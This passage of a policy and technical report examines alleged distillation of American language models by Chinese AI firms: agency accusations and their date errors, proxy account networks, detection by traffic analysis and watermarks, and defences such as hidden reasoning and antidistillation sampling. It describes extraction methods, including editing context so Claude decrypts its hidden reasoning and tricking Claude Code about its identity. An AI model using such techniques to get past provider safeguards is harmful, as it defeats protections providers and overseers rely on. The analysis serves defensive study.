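| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Four Claude models, two Gemini 2.5 previews, several versions of GPT-4, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3; legal work, writing, agents, question answering |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Six Claude models including Fable 5, several GPT models from GPT-3 to GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 models, Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2 and K3; software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
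| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen models; software engineering, customer service, images and characters |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus, three Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro | M2; reasoning traces, software engineering, reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models, five GPT models from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5.2 | Step 4; coding and agents |
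| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of training data |

Two of the agencies' accusations identify both the source model and the model trained on its data. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train K2. They also say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

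These lists include some uses that are not adversarial distillation. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone build on it. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal programming. This would have broken Anthropic's ban on customers in China, but using a model to write software is different from training another model on its answers.

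The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much their models improved. The advisory does not compare models trained with and without the extracted answers, which would test the claim, or even measure what share of the training data those answers made up.

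### Problems with the advisory's dates

The entry for DeepSeek can't be right as written. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Release dates contradict this:

| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
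| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

DeepSeek could not have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1, which came out eight months earlier. At most three of the twelve models were publicly available before R1: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini. Sonnet 4.5 also came out well after mid-2025, so DeepSeek could not have distilled it for any model in the period given.

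The claim is more plausible if "R1" and "V3" include later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have contributed to the May version of R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to V3.2. But GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 came out after the R1 update, and V3.2 falls outside the stated period. Either the period is wrong or the agencies matched some teacher models with the wrong student models.

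The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so Gemini 3 Pro could have contributed only to a later version of M2.

The campaigns may still have happened despite these errors. The agencies may have good records of DeepSeek querying all twelve models but have been careless in describing what it did with the answers. But the list isn't evidence that DeepSeek built the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington, by copying Claude, Gemini or Grok. The case that DeepSeek built R1 by copying other companies' models has to rest on OpenAI's older models, and therefore largely on OpenAI's own statements.

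The dates also matter to a dispute over how much DeepSeek spent on V3. DeepSeek reported that the model cost $5.6 million to train, which shook investors' confidence in American AI companies' spending. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called this the advisory's sharpest line.

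DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The report came out in December 2024, before most of the twelve models existed, so those models' answers cannot be a hidden cost of the original V3. Independent estimates of computing power also suggest that V3 was cheap. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2025 that V3 had probably cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. Fist calculated that V3 needed about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips for three months, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed about 20,000.

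Buying answers would not have closed that gap, since even 150 billion tokens would have cost only $2.25 million at $15 per million tokens. The agencies may instead mean that DeepSeek benefited from research that OpenAI had paid for. That is a reasonable point, but it applies to some degree to every company that learns from a competitor.

### How the companies are said to get access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict access from China, so the accused companies would have needed other ways to reach the models. According to the agencies and Anthropic, the most common is a proxy account network, which Chinese users call a "transfer station". An operator opens thousands of accounts and resells access. Anthropic says operators use fictitious identities, fake or stolen credit cards, and API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and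 when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The operators also serve ordinary customers, such as Chinese programmers who want to use Claude, and these customers' requests are mixed in with the distillers'. So an outsider can't tell how many of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted in February came from the three companies' distillation projects and how many came from their employees' daily work or from unrelated customers of the same networks.

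Cloud platforms and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through a single interface, provide another way to access the models. The agencies also accuse the Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, so a team that uses it constantly pays far less per token than it would through the API.

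Some companies allegedly buy transcripts of conversations with American models instead of querying the models themselves. Anthropic says that operators of proxy networks save their customers' conversations without telling them and sell them to AI developers. The buyers need no account, and because the original requests came from customers using the model normally, its owner can't distinguish them from other normal use. Anthropic also accuses some developers of Chinese models of secretly sending their users' requests to Claude instead of to their own models and keeping the exchanges for training.

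### What outsiders can check

The best public evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers comes from the developers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a story that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

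Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents so they could train a smaller model to organise such teams. None of the three institutions responded to Reuters. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

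These documents show that the practice is common and that many researchers do it openly. They don't mention stolen credit cards or false identities, and the projects are tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic has described. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models but allow exceptions, so a published paper doesn't prove a violation.

The public evidence for the large campaigns consists of the accusers' summaries. The accusing companies hold the account records, prompts and network data, and have shared some technical indicators with one another, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies have not published the intelligence behind their advisory. As a result, no independent researcher has been able to check whether a given account belonged to the company Anthropic named, or whether the answers it received were used to train a particular model.

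More official bodies have made the accusation than have investigated it independently. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report, with a classified annex, after a seven-month inquiry. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool, but these American companies use Chinese models and would know little about how Chinese developers trained them. Their findings on extraction drew on the September advisory, classified briefings and talks with the leading American AI developers. Some of the evidence behind the classified material may be independent of those developers, but the public can't tell how much.

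### How much extraction explains Chinese progress

The joint report's third finding is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

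Anthropic's position is between these. In February, it wrote that Chinese advances depended "in significant part" on extraction, and used this to defend export controls. Critics of the controls had cited Chinese companies' rapid progress as evidence that restricting chips didn't work. Anthropic argued that progress achieved by copying was not evidence against the controls, and that restricting chips would also limit copying, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips too. The argument is coherent, but it gives Anthropic another reason to emphasise extraction.

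Commentators often make a weaker, more defensible claim. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concluded after the February disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Even the two people who disputed the official view would probably agree with that. The disagreement is about how much of the gains came from engineering, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the accusers have published no figures on this.

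Technical work suggests that distillation has a substantial but limited effect. Epoch AI thought it could save computing power, and the saving would be a large advantage for a company that cannot buy enough chips, but Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time.

R1 supports the sceptics' view, because an early version made its large gains in mathematics through reinforcement learning, without a teacher model. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them from o1's answers. V3 may well have absorbed some of ChatGPT's writing from the web or elsewhere, but this would not explain gains made after V3's training ended. Extraction could matter more for newer models such as K3, and for coding agents in particular, because the alleged campaigns were much larger and concentrated on the abilities those agents need.

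The accusers' own documents include other factors that could help explain why Chinese models are cheap and capable, whether or not their developers distilled anything. The House committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power allow leading Chinese developers to run at heavy losses and undercut American prices. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's latest servers.

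American officials have also disagreed about how good the copies are. Kratsios wrote in the April 2026 memorandum that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The House committees warned in November that the newest model from Z.AI, which they call Zhipu, was close to the best American models in cyber attacks. Both statements could be true, since distilled models can be strong in some areas and unreliable in others, but the more capable the Chinese models are in general use, the harder it is to explain their abilities by imitation alone.

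American developers also learn from their Chinese competitors. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, July 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. China's commerce ministry has also accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Developers of open models usually intend others to build on them, so this use does not answer the charge of using false accounts. It does show that Chinese developers have produced work that American engineers want to use.

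Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test than any of these arguments. If they have cut extraction from Claude by 90% or more, and if extraction is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, then those companies' next models should improve more slowly, especially at the coding and agent tasks for which they relied on Claude. The test will be imperfect because the companies may have saved earlier answers, bought transcripts or turned to OpenAI's and Google's models, and tighter chip controls could slow them down at the same time. But if their models keep improving at the same pace, it will be hard to argue that distillation was the main reason for their progress.

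## Detecting extraction and tracing it to an actor

A provider can look for signs of distillation by searching its own records for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. These records can show that someone collected answers, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. Anyone with access to a suspected student model can also test it for traces of the teacher. Even if these traces show that the student's training data included the teacher's text, they can't show how the text got there.

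### Signals in the traffic

CNAS divides the signals in a provider's traffic into four groups: what users ask for in their prompts, who holds the account, where the requests come from, and how the account is used over time. A developer that serves its model through its own API can see all four.

High volume is the most obvious signal. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price. Distillers also tend to reuse one prompt template with thousands of problems, and to concentrate on a few abilities that are valuable for training. Coordination between accounts is another signal. Anthropic found that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that software was splitting one stream of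 requests among them.

A classifier can combine these signals into a single score. Developers train it on accounts they have already identified as fraudulent or legitimate, which determines how much each signal counts. Anthropic has built several classifiers, including one for prompts that try to make Claude write out its reasoning, but it has published little about how they work. Academic research shows more about what such tools can do.

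### From single accounts to groups

An early method, *PRADA* (Juuti and colleagues, 2019), protects image classifiers by comparing one customer's queries with each other. Attackers at the time often took a few real images and altered them in fixed steps to find where the classifier's answer changed. PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the most similar earlier one with the same label. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for honest customers, while an attacker's altered images produce many nearly identical distances.

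Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates how well they fit a bell curve:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar{x}$ is their average, and the constants $a_i$ are calculated from the values expected in a sample from a normal distribution. $W$ is at most 1, and PRADA raises an alarm if $W$ falls below a chosen threshold.

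On a model that classified handwritten digits, the PRADA detector caught two attacks within 130 queries and raised no false alarms. A third attack took 5,560 queries to catch because it began with 5,000 random images. On a model that classified road signs, the threshold that avoided all false alarms missed one attack. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms on images from a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

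*D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA has trouble detecting attackers who send only ordinary images. People who distill language models have the same advantage, since they can use ordinary exam questions and programming tasks.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared whole batches of queries with a provider's past traffic instead. They converted each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated

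$$D = \bar{s}_{\text{new}} + \bar{s}_{\text{past}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{between}},$$

where the first two terms are the average similarity within the new batch and within past traffic, and the third is the average similarity between them. Suppose two queries have a similarity of 1 if they are about the same subject and 0 otherwise. If past traffic was half programming and half letter-writing, and a new batch is 90% programming, then $D = 0.82 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.32$. If the new batch had the same mixture as before, $D$ would be 0.

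With batches of 1,500 queries, the method wrongly flagged 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 94% of batches when a tenth of the queries came from an attacker, and 59% when a twentieth did. A version of PRADA adapted for text wrongly flagged 7.3% of normal batches and missed more than a fifth of the batches that came entirely from an attacker.

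The method's error rates were higher on real conversations. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested it on chatbot logs, where popular subjects change from week to week. The method raised false alarms 11.6% of the time and caught 60% of simulated campaigns to collect mathematics answers.

Khilar built a detector that looks for groups of accounts whose request topics shift together. In a final test on 17 weeks of new data, it caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that checked each account separately had caught almost none in earlier tests. When the campaign's accounts also carried ordinary requests, as accounts in proxy networks do, the best version of the detector caught 50% to 96%. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved a student model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign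 did, so even imperfect monitoring can make distillation less effective.

However, the 50 accounts in each simulated campaign made up 14% to 50% of all the accounts examined. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. One version of the detector also gave false alarms when several accounts ran a standard mathematics test, as a customer comparing models might. It flagged these groups in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged distillers.

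### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even a detector with low error rates can flag mostly innocent customers, because distillers are rare. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February. Suppose a provider has that many among 10 million accounts, and its detector catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of legitimate accounts. It would flag 23,760 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 legitimate ones, so only about 19% of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent.

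| Legitimate accounts wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 123,520 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 33,736 | 70% |
| 0.01% | 24,758 | 96% |

Anthropic's classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). If that rate is per request rather than per account, heavy users could still be wrongly flagged. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

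Combining signals can make detection more accurate. Suppose the first detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate accounts, and a second signal is ten times as common among fraudulent accounts as among legitimate ones. If the two are unrelated, 70% of the flagged accounts that also show the second signal will be fraudulent. The second signal adds less when the two are related, as signals often are in practice. For example, a legitimate company testing a model may send a high volume of repetitive prompts about one subject, which would trigger three signals at once.

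Many fraudulent accounts serve resellers' ordinary customers rather than distillers. A provider may be justified in closing these accounts for breaking its rules, but it would need more evidence to accuse someone of distillation.

### Models that name the wrong developer

Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of distillation, because a model can learn to repeat those names from the many chatbot conversations on the web. People hired to write training examples may also use ChatGPT without telling the developer.

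If the developer is secretly forwarding requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges some developers do, the answer would not be evidence of how the developer trained its own model.

### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make its model's text easier to trace by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common method, before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to label a random part of the vocabulary, such as a quarter, as "green". It then raises the logits of the green tokens. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the green lists and count the green tokens in a text.

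A student trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found. Suppose 27% of the tokens in a student's answers are green, when chance alone would give 25%. In 100 tokens, the difference is two tokens and means nothing. In 10,000 tokens, it is 200, while the standard deviation is

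$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 43.$$

The excess is 4.6 standard deviations, which would occur by chance in about two tests in a million.

This calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, so the tester must count each repeated phrase only once and exclude phrases the student could have copied from a watermarked prompt. When Sander and colleagues did not exclude those phrases, their test of students available only through an API produced overwhelming evidence that models had been trained on watermarked text when they had not.

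In the main experiment, the student was an early 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 100,000 instructions and answers written by a Llama 2 model. The table gives the share of training data that had to be watermarked for detection, and the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if the student had not trained on watermarked text.

| Access to the student | Provider kept the answers it sent to the developer | Provider doesn't know which answers the developer got |
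|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% of data, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% of data, p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Text from an API | 1% of data, p below 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10% of data, p below 10⁻⁵ |

Further training on human-written text weakened the trace but did not remove it. In one test, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The trace was very strong when the watermark's green lists depended on only the previous token, and almost absent when they depended on the previous four.

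*TextSeal* (2026) found no meaningful difference in quality between watermarked and ordinary answers to 6,000 questions in several languages. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) gives a mathematical upper limit on the false-positive rate of a similar method. Its experiments used 100 trials with fingerprinted student models and 100 with unfingerprinted ones, though it notes that real cases might not be so evenly balanced.

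A watermark helps only if the provider added it before the developer collected the text. It also can't show whether the developer queried the model through false accounts or instead bought transcripts or collected watermarked text from the web.

### Recognising the teacher without a watermark

Other tests check a student model's writing for patterns typical of its teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text from five open models. Similar wording was almost useless for identifying the teacher, but grammar worked better. A classifier using common sequences of four parts of speech, such as an adjective, a noun, a preposition and another noun, identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The classifier always chose one of the five candidates, so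 it would have named the wrong model if the real teacher had not been on the list.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in such tests. For each candidate teacher, they calculated

$$\text{score} = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{student}},$$

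where $\ell$ is a model's average loss on the teacher's answers, a measure of how badly it predicts them. Suppose the student's loss is 0.60 on teacher A's answers and 0.45 on teacher B's. B looks like the better match, but its text may simply be easier to predict. If the earlier version's losses were 0.90 and 0.50, training improved the predictions by 0.30 for A and only 0.05 for B, so A is the likelier teacher.

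The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers had trained, and for seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It was less reliable at determining whether a model had been distilled from any of the candidates, which requires a threshold for how far the top score must exceed the next one. The threshold gave the right answer in 63 of 76 cases for new students of familiar teachers, but in only 46 of 76 for students of unfamiliar teachers. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the full test wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

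The test requires the student's probabilities, which are available for the many Chinese models with public weights. It also seems to require the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they did not identify R1 as the teacher of any model distilled from it. American providers usually hide these traces, so the test may fail for the closed models they most want to protect.

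The researchers also tested R1, and OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model ranked near the top of the possible teachers. The researchers called this result preliminary, partly because the candidates may have learned from one another and a real model may have had several teachers. It is too weak to settle the dispute between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

### Bessent's statement about watermarks

On 21 July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business that "we are finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported. *Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms Could Face US Sanctions Over IP Theft* reports that he named no companies and gave no technical evidence. China's commerce ministry has denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

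Taken literally, Bessent's statement would mean that an American developer had watermarked its text and someone with the secret key had found the watermark in Chinese models. This is technically possible. The developer could support the claim without revealing the key by naming the models it tested and publishing the number of tokens, the p-values and the results for models known not to have trained on its text. Bessent's statement came with none of this evidence, and the summary of findings in the security agencies' September advisory does not mention watermarks.

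Bessent may have used "watermarks" to mean accidental traces. Rawat and colleagues found one in models trained on the outputs of o1, which uses unusual characters more often than other models. All four student models they tested had clearly inherited this pattern. However, three of nine comparison models that they did not expect to have learned from o1 showed a smaller but statistically significant version of it. Such a trace could justify further investigation, but it is much weaker evidence than a deliberate watermark. Bessent could also have been using the term loosely for models calling themselves Claude or ChatGPT, or even for evidence from account records.

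The day after Bessent spoke, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Bessent could have been referring to another developer's watermarks or to older Chinese models. But without a published test, outsiders have no good reason to treat his statement as technical evidence.

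### From an account to a state

To trace a campaign, investigators have to link accounts to a reseller, the reseller to a company and, in some accusations, the company to a state. Each link adds uncertainty. If they were 90% sure of each of the three links, and the errors were independent, they could be only about 73% sure of the whole chain.

Investigators need shared payment details, network addresses or timing to link accounts to a reseller. They don't need to know who runs the accounts at this stage. Anthropic, for example, uses internal labels to track groups that misuse its models. Once investigators have identified some of the accounts, the content of the queries can help them find others. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and recovered at least 96%, though under favourable test conditions that included knowing the campaign's size.

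Developers often cannot trace requests to an actor when the requests pass through another company. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it will not share their prompts or the answers with model developers. Aggregators such as OpenRouter may replace the customer's credentials and network address with their own. They know who the customer is but have no obligation to tell the developer. If a distiller runs its own forwarding software, no third party has that information. A distiller can also split a campaign among several providers, leaving each with only part of the evidence. CNAS suggests that companies compare hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts, to find matches without sharing the text.

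Investigators need a reseller's customer records or a clue in the requests themselves to link the reseller to a company. Anthropic says request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers in 2024 saw people they believed to be affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Such clues are not always available, and resellers outside the United States have little reason to hand over their records. The reseller CloseAI advertises Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, but even if this is true, their employees may have used the models only for programming or translation.

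Investigators must therefore also show that the company trained a model on the answers. A provider could combine both kinds of evidence by using a separate key to watermark the answers it sends to a suspicious network. If it later found that watermark in a company's model, it would have good evidence that the network's answers had reached the company. The company might still have bought transcripts from the reseller rather than ordered the campaign.

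The link to a state is the hardest to establish. The security agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than that it ordered or paid for them. CNAS notes that CloseAI and another reseller send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and that Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with the security services. This suggests that the state could obtain the data, but the same carriers also handle much ordinary Chinese internet traffic. Proving that the state directed a campaign would require something like an order, a contract or an intercepted message. Intelligence agencies may have such evidence, but publishing it could expose their sources.

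## Reducing what each query reveals

A provider that can't reliably tell distillers from other customers can still limit what distillers gain from each query. It can return less information, restrict who may use the model, or change the text so that it is less useful for training another model. All these measures also burden honest customers.

### Withholding scores and reasoning

Most providers have restricted access to log-probabilities since the 2024 attacks. This makes parameter recovery much harder, but it does little against distillers, who can train on the model's text output. The restrictions also deprive outside researchers of a direct measure of how confident a model is in each word, and auditors of one of the better ways to check whether a provider has quietly replaced one model with another.

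Some providers have also removed prefill, a feature that lets customers write the first words of the model's answer. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic dropped it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Prefill gives a user more control over the output, which can help a distiller, but honest developers also used it to keep answers in a fixed format.

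Reasoning traces matter more to distillers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show customers summaries instead of full traces. According to a Chinese news report, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic compared student models trained on each. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, the comparison doesn't show how much the student still learned from the summaries.

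Further training may also narrow that gap. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small student models on material derived from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After reinforcement learning, the Claude and GPT students did about as well as students trained on the same models' full traces. The researchers had no full Gemini traces for comparison. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and were tested only on mathematics, so the result may not hold for large coding models. The paper also points out that earlier tests of such defences, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, measured the student immediately after distillation, while a serious competitor would probably go on to reinforcement learning.

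Summaries of a model's reasoning make it harder for a user to find the step where an answer went wrong, and for a safety auditor to check whether that reasoning matches the model's stated reasons. One benefit for users is that summaries can leave out passwords and other secrets that appear in the full trace.

### Preserved thinking

Hiding a reasoning trace is difficult when the model needs it again. An agent working through a long task has to remember its earlier reasoning, so Anthropic's API sends the trace to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block", and the customer's software returns it with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the part of the conversation that precedes a block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Distillers commonly used this technique.

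The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed and continue. The check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most abuse among new accounts.

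On four of these models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for distillers to continue saved conversations after Anthropic bans an account. It also protects private information in a transcript that a customer shares or leaks. Anthropic separately restricts the transfer of reasoning from its stronger models to weaker ones with fewer safeguards.

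Many honest developers also edit conversations. Their software may shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these functions, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. If they remove the reasoning blocks instead, the model may produce far more output tokens, which raises the bill. Researchers who change one earlier message to see how the model's behaviour changes must also either accept an error or lose the model's previous reasoning.

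Anthropic combines preserved thinking with classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Honest customers should therefore rarely pay for a wrongly blocked request, while a distiller would pay for every failed attempt. But the errors probably won't fall evenly, because someone who studies how models reason is more likely to trigger the classifier than someone who uses Claude to write letters.

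Anthropic's estimate that distillers now collect 90% to 99% less data applies to these measures together, so it doesn't show how much preserved thinking contributed. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At $4 to $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $4 million to $15 million. A provider that does nothing keeps that income and may gain the customers that a stricter competitor turns away.

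### Restricting who can ask

Anthropic's ban on selling Claude in China also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. AI News reports that the company has also tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts. Identity checks make false accounts harder to open, but they also delay honest applicants and can exclude unaffiliated people, such as independent security researchers.

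Regional limits shut out Chinese programmers and academics who have no interest in distillation. Some of these users turn to proxy account networks, where distillers can hide among them. Regional limits may therefore make distillation both more expensive and harder to detect.

Rate limits are a weak defence against a campaign with thousands of accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each. The 25,000 accounts that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba averaged about 1,150 over six weeks, or 27 a day. A programmer using a coding agent can easily exceed that. Some accounts must have been much busier than average, and a limit would slow those down, but a limit low enough to stop the whole campaign would make the product useless for many customers.

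Access rules also have to cover cloud platforms and resellers, or distillers will use those instead. Preserved thinking applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it works even where Anthropic sees little of the traffic. Detecting a campaign spread across several platforms is harder. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare activity with one another. This could expose honest customers' prompts or account details to more companies, and some businesses choose a cloud platform partly because it promises not to share that information.

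### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also keep an answer readable but make it less useful as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher, the model being copied, picks each token. The provider can't see the student model trained on those answers, so it substitutes a small model of its own, called the proxy. The provider then chooses an ability to protect, such as solving mathematics problems.

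Before answering any queries, the provider calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would most quickly make it worse at mathematics. This direction of change is the gradient of the proxy's loss, written $g$. The provider saves a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies of the proxy calculate a log-probability for every candidate. The difference between them gives token $i$ a score:

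$$\Delta_i = \frac{\ln p_{\text{worse}}(i) - \ln p_{\text{proxy}}(i)}{\epsilon}.$$

The score is positive if the damaged copy assigns the token a higher probability than the original does. Training a student on a token changes the student's weights to make that token more likely. If the student resembles the proxy, training on a token with a positive score should therefore push the student's weights partly in the harmful direction.

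The teacher then picks token $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln p_{\text{teacher}}(i)}{\tau} + \lambda \Delta_i\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. When $\lambda$ is 0, this is ordinary sampling. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and their scores are −1, 1 and 0. With $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The teacher now picks the second token as often as the first, though it originally considered the first much better. A token that the teacher thinks almost impossible usually stays unlikely, which keeps most of the text sensible.

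Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and took the proxy and student from different model families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so the provider didn't need to know the student's architecture. With the defence on, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, but training on its text left the student worse at them than before. Raising the temperature did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Libon and colleagues summarise the trade-off as about a 40% loss in the student's accuracy for a 20% loss in the teacher's.

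That is a serious drawback for customers, who get worse answers from the teacher whether or not they are distilling it. The provider must also run two copies of the proxy for every token and choose in advance which abilities to protect.

### Whether the damage lasts

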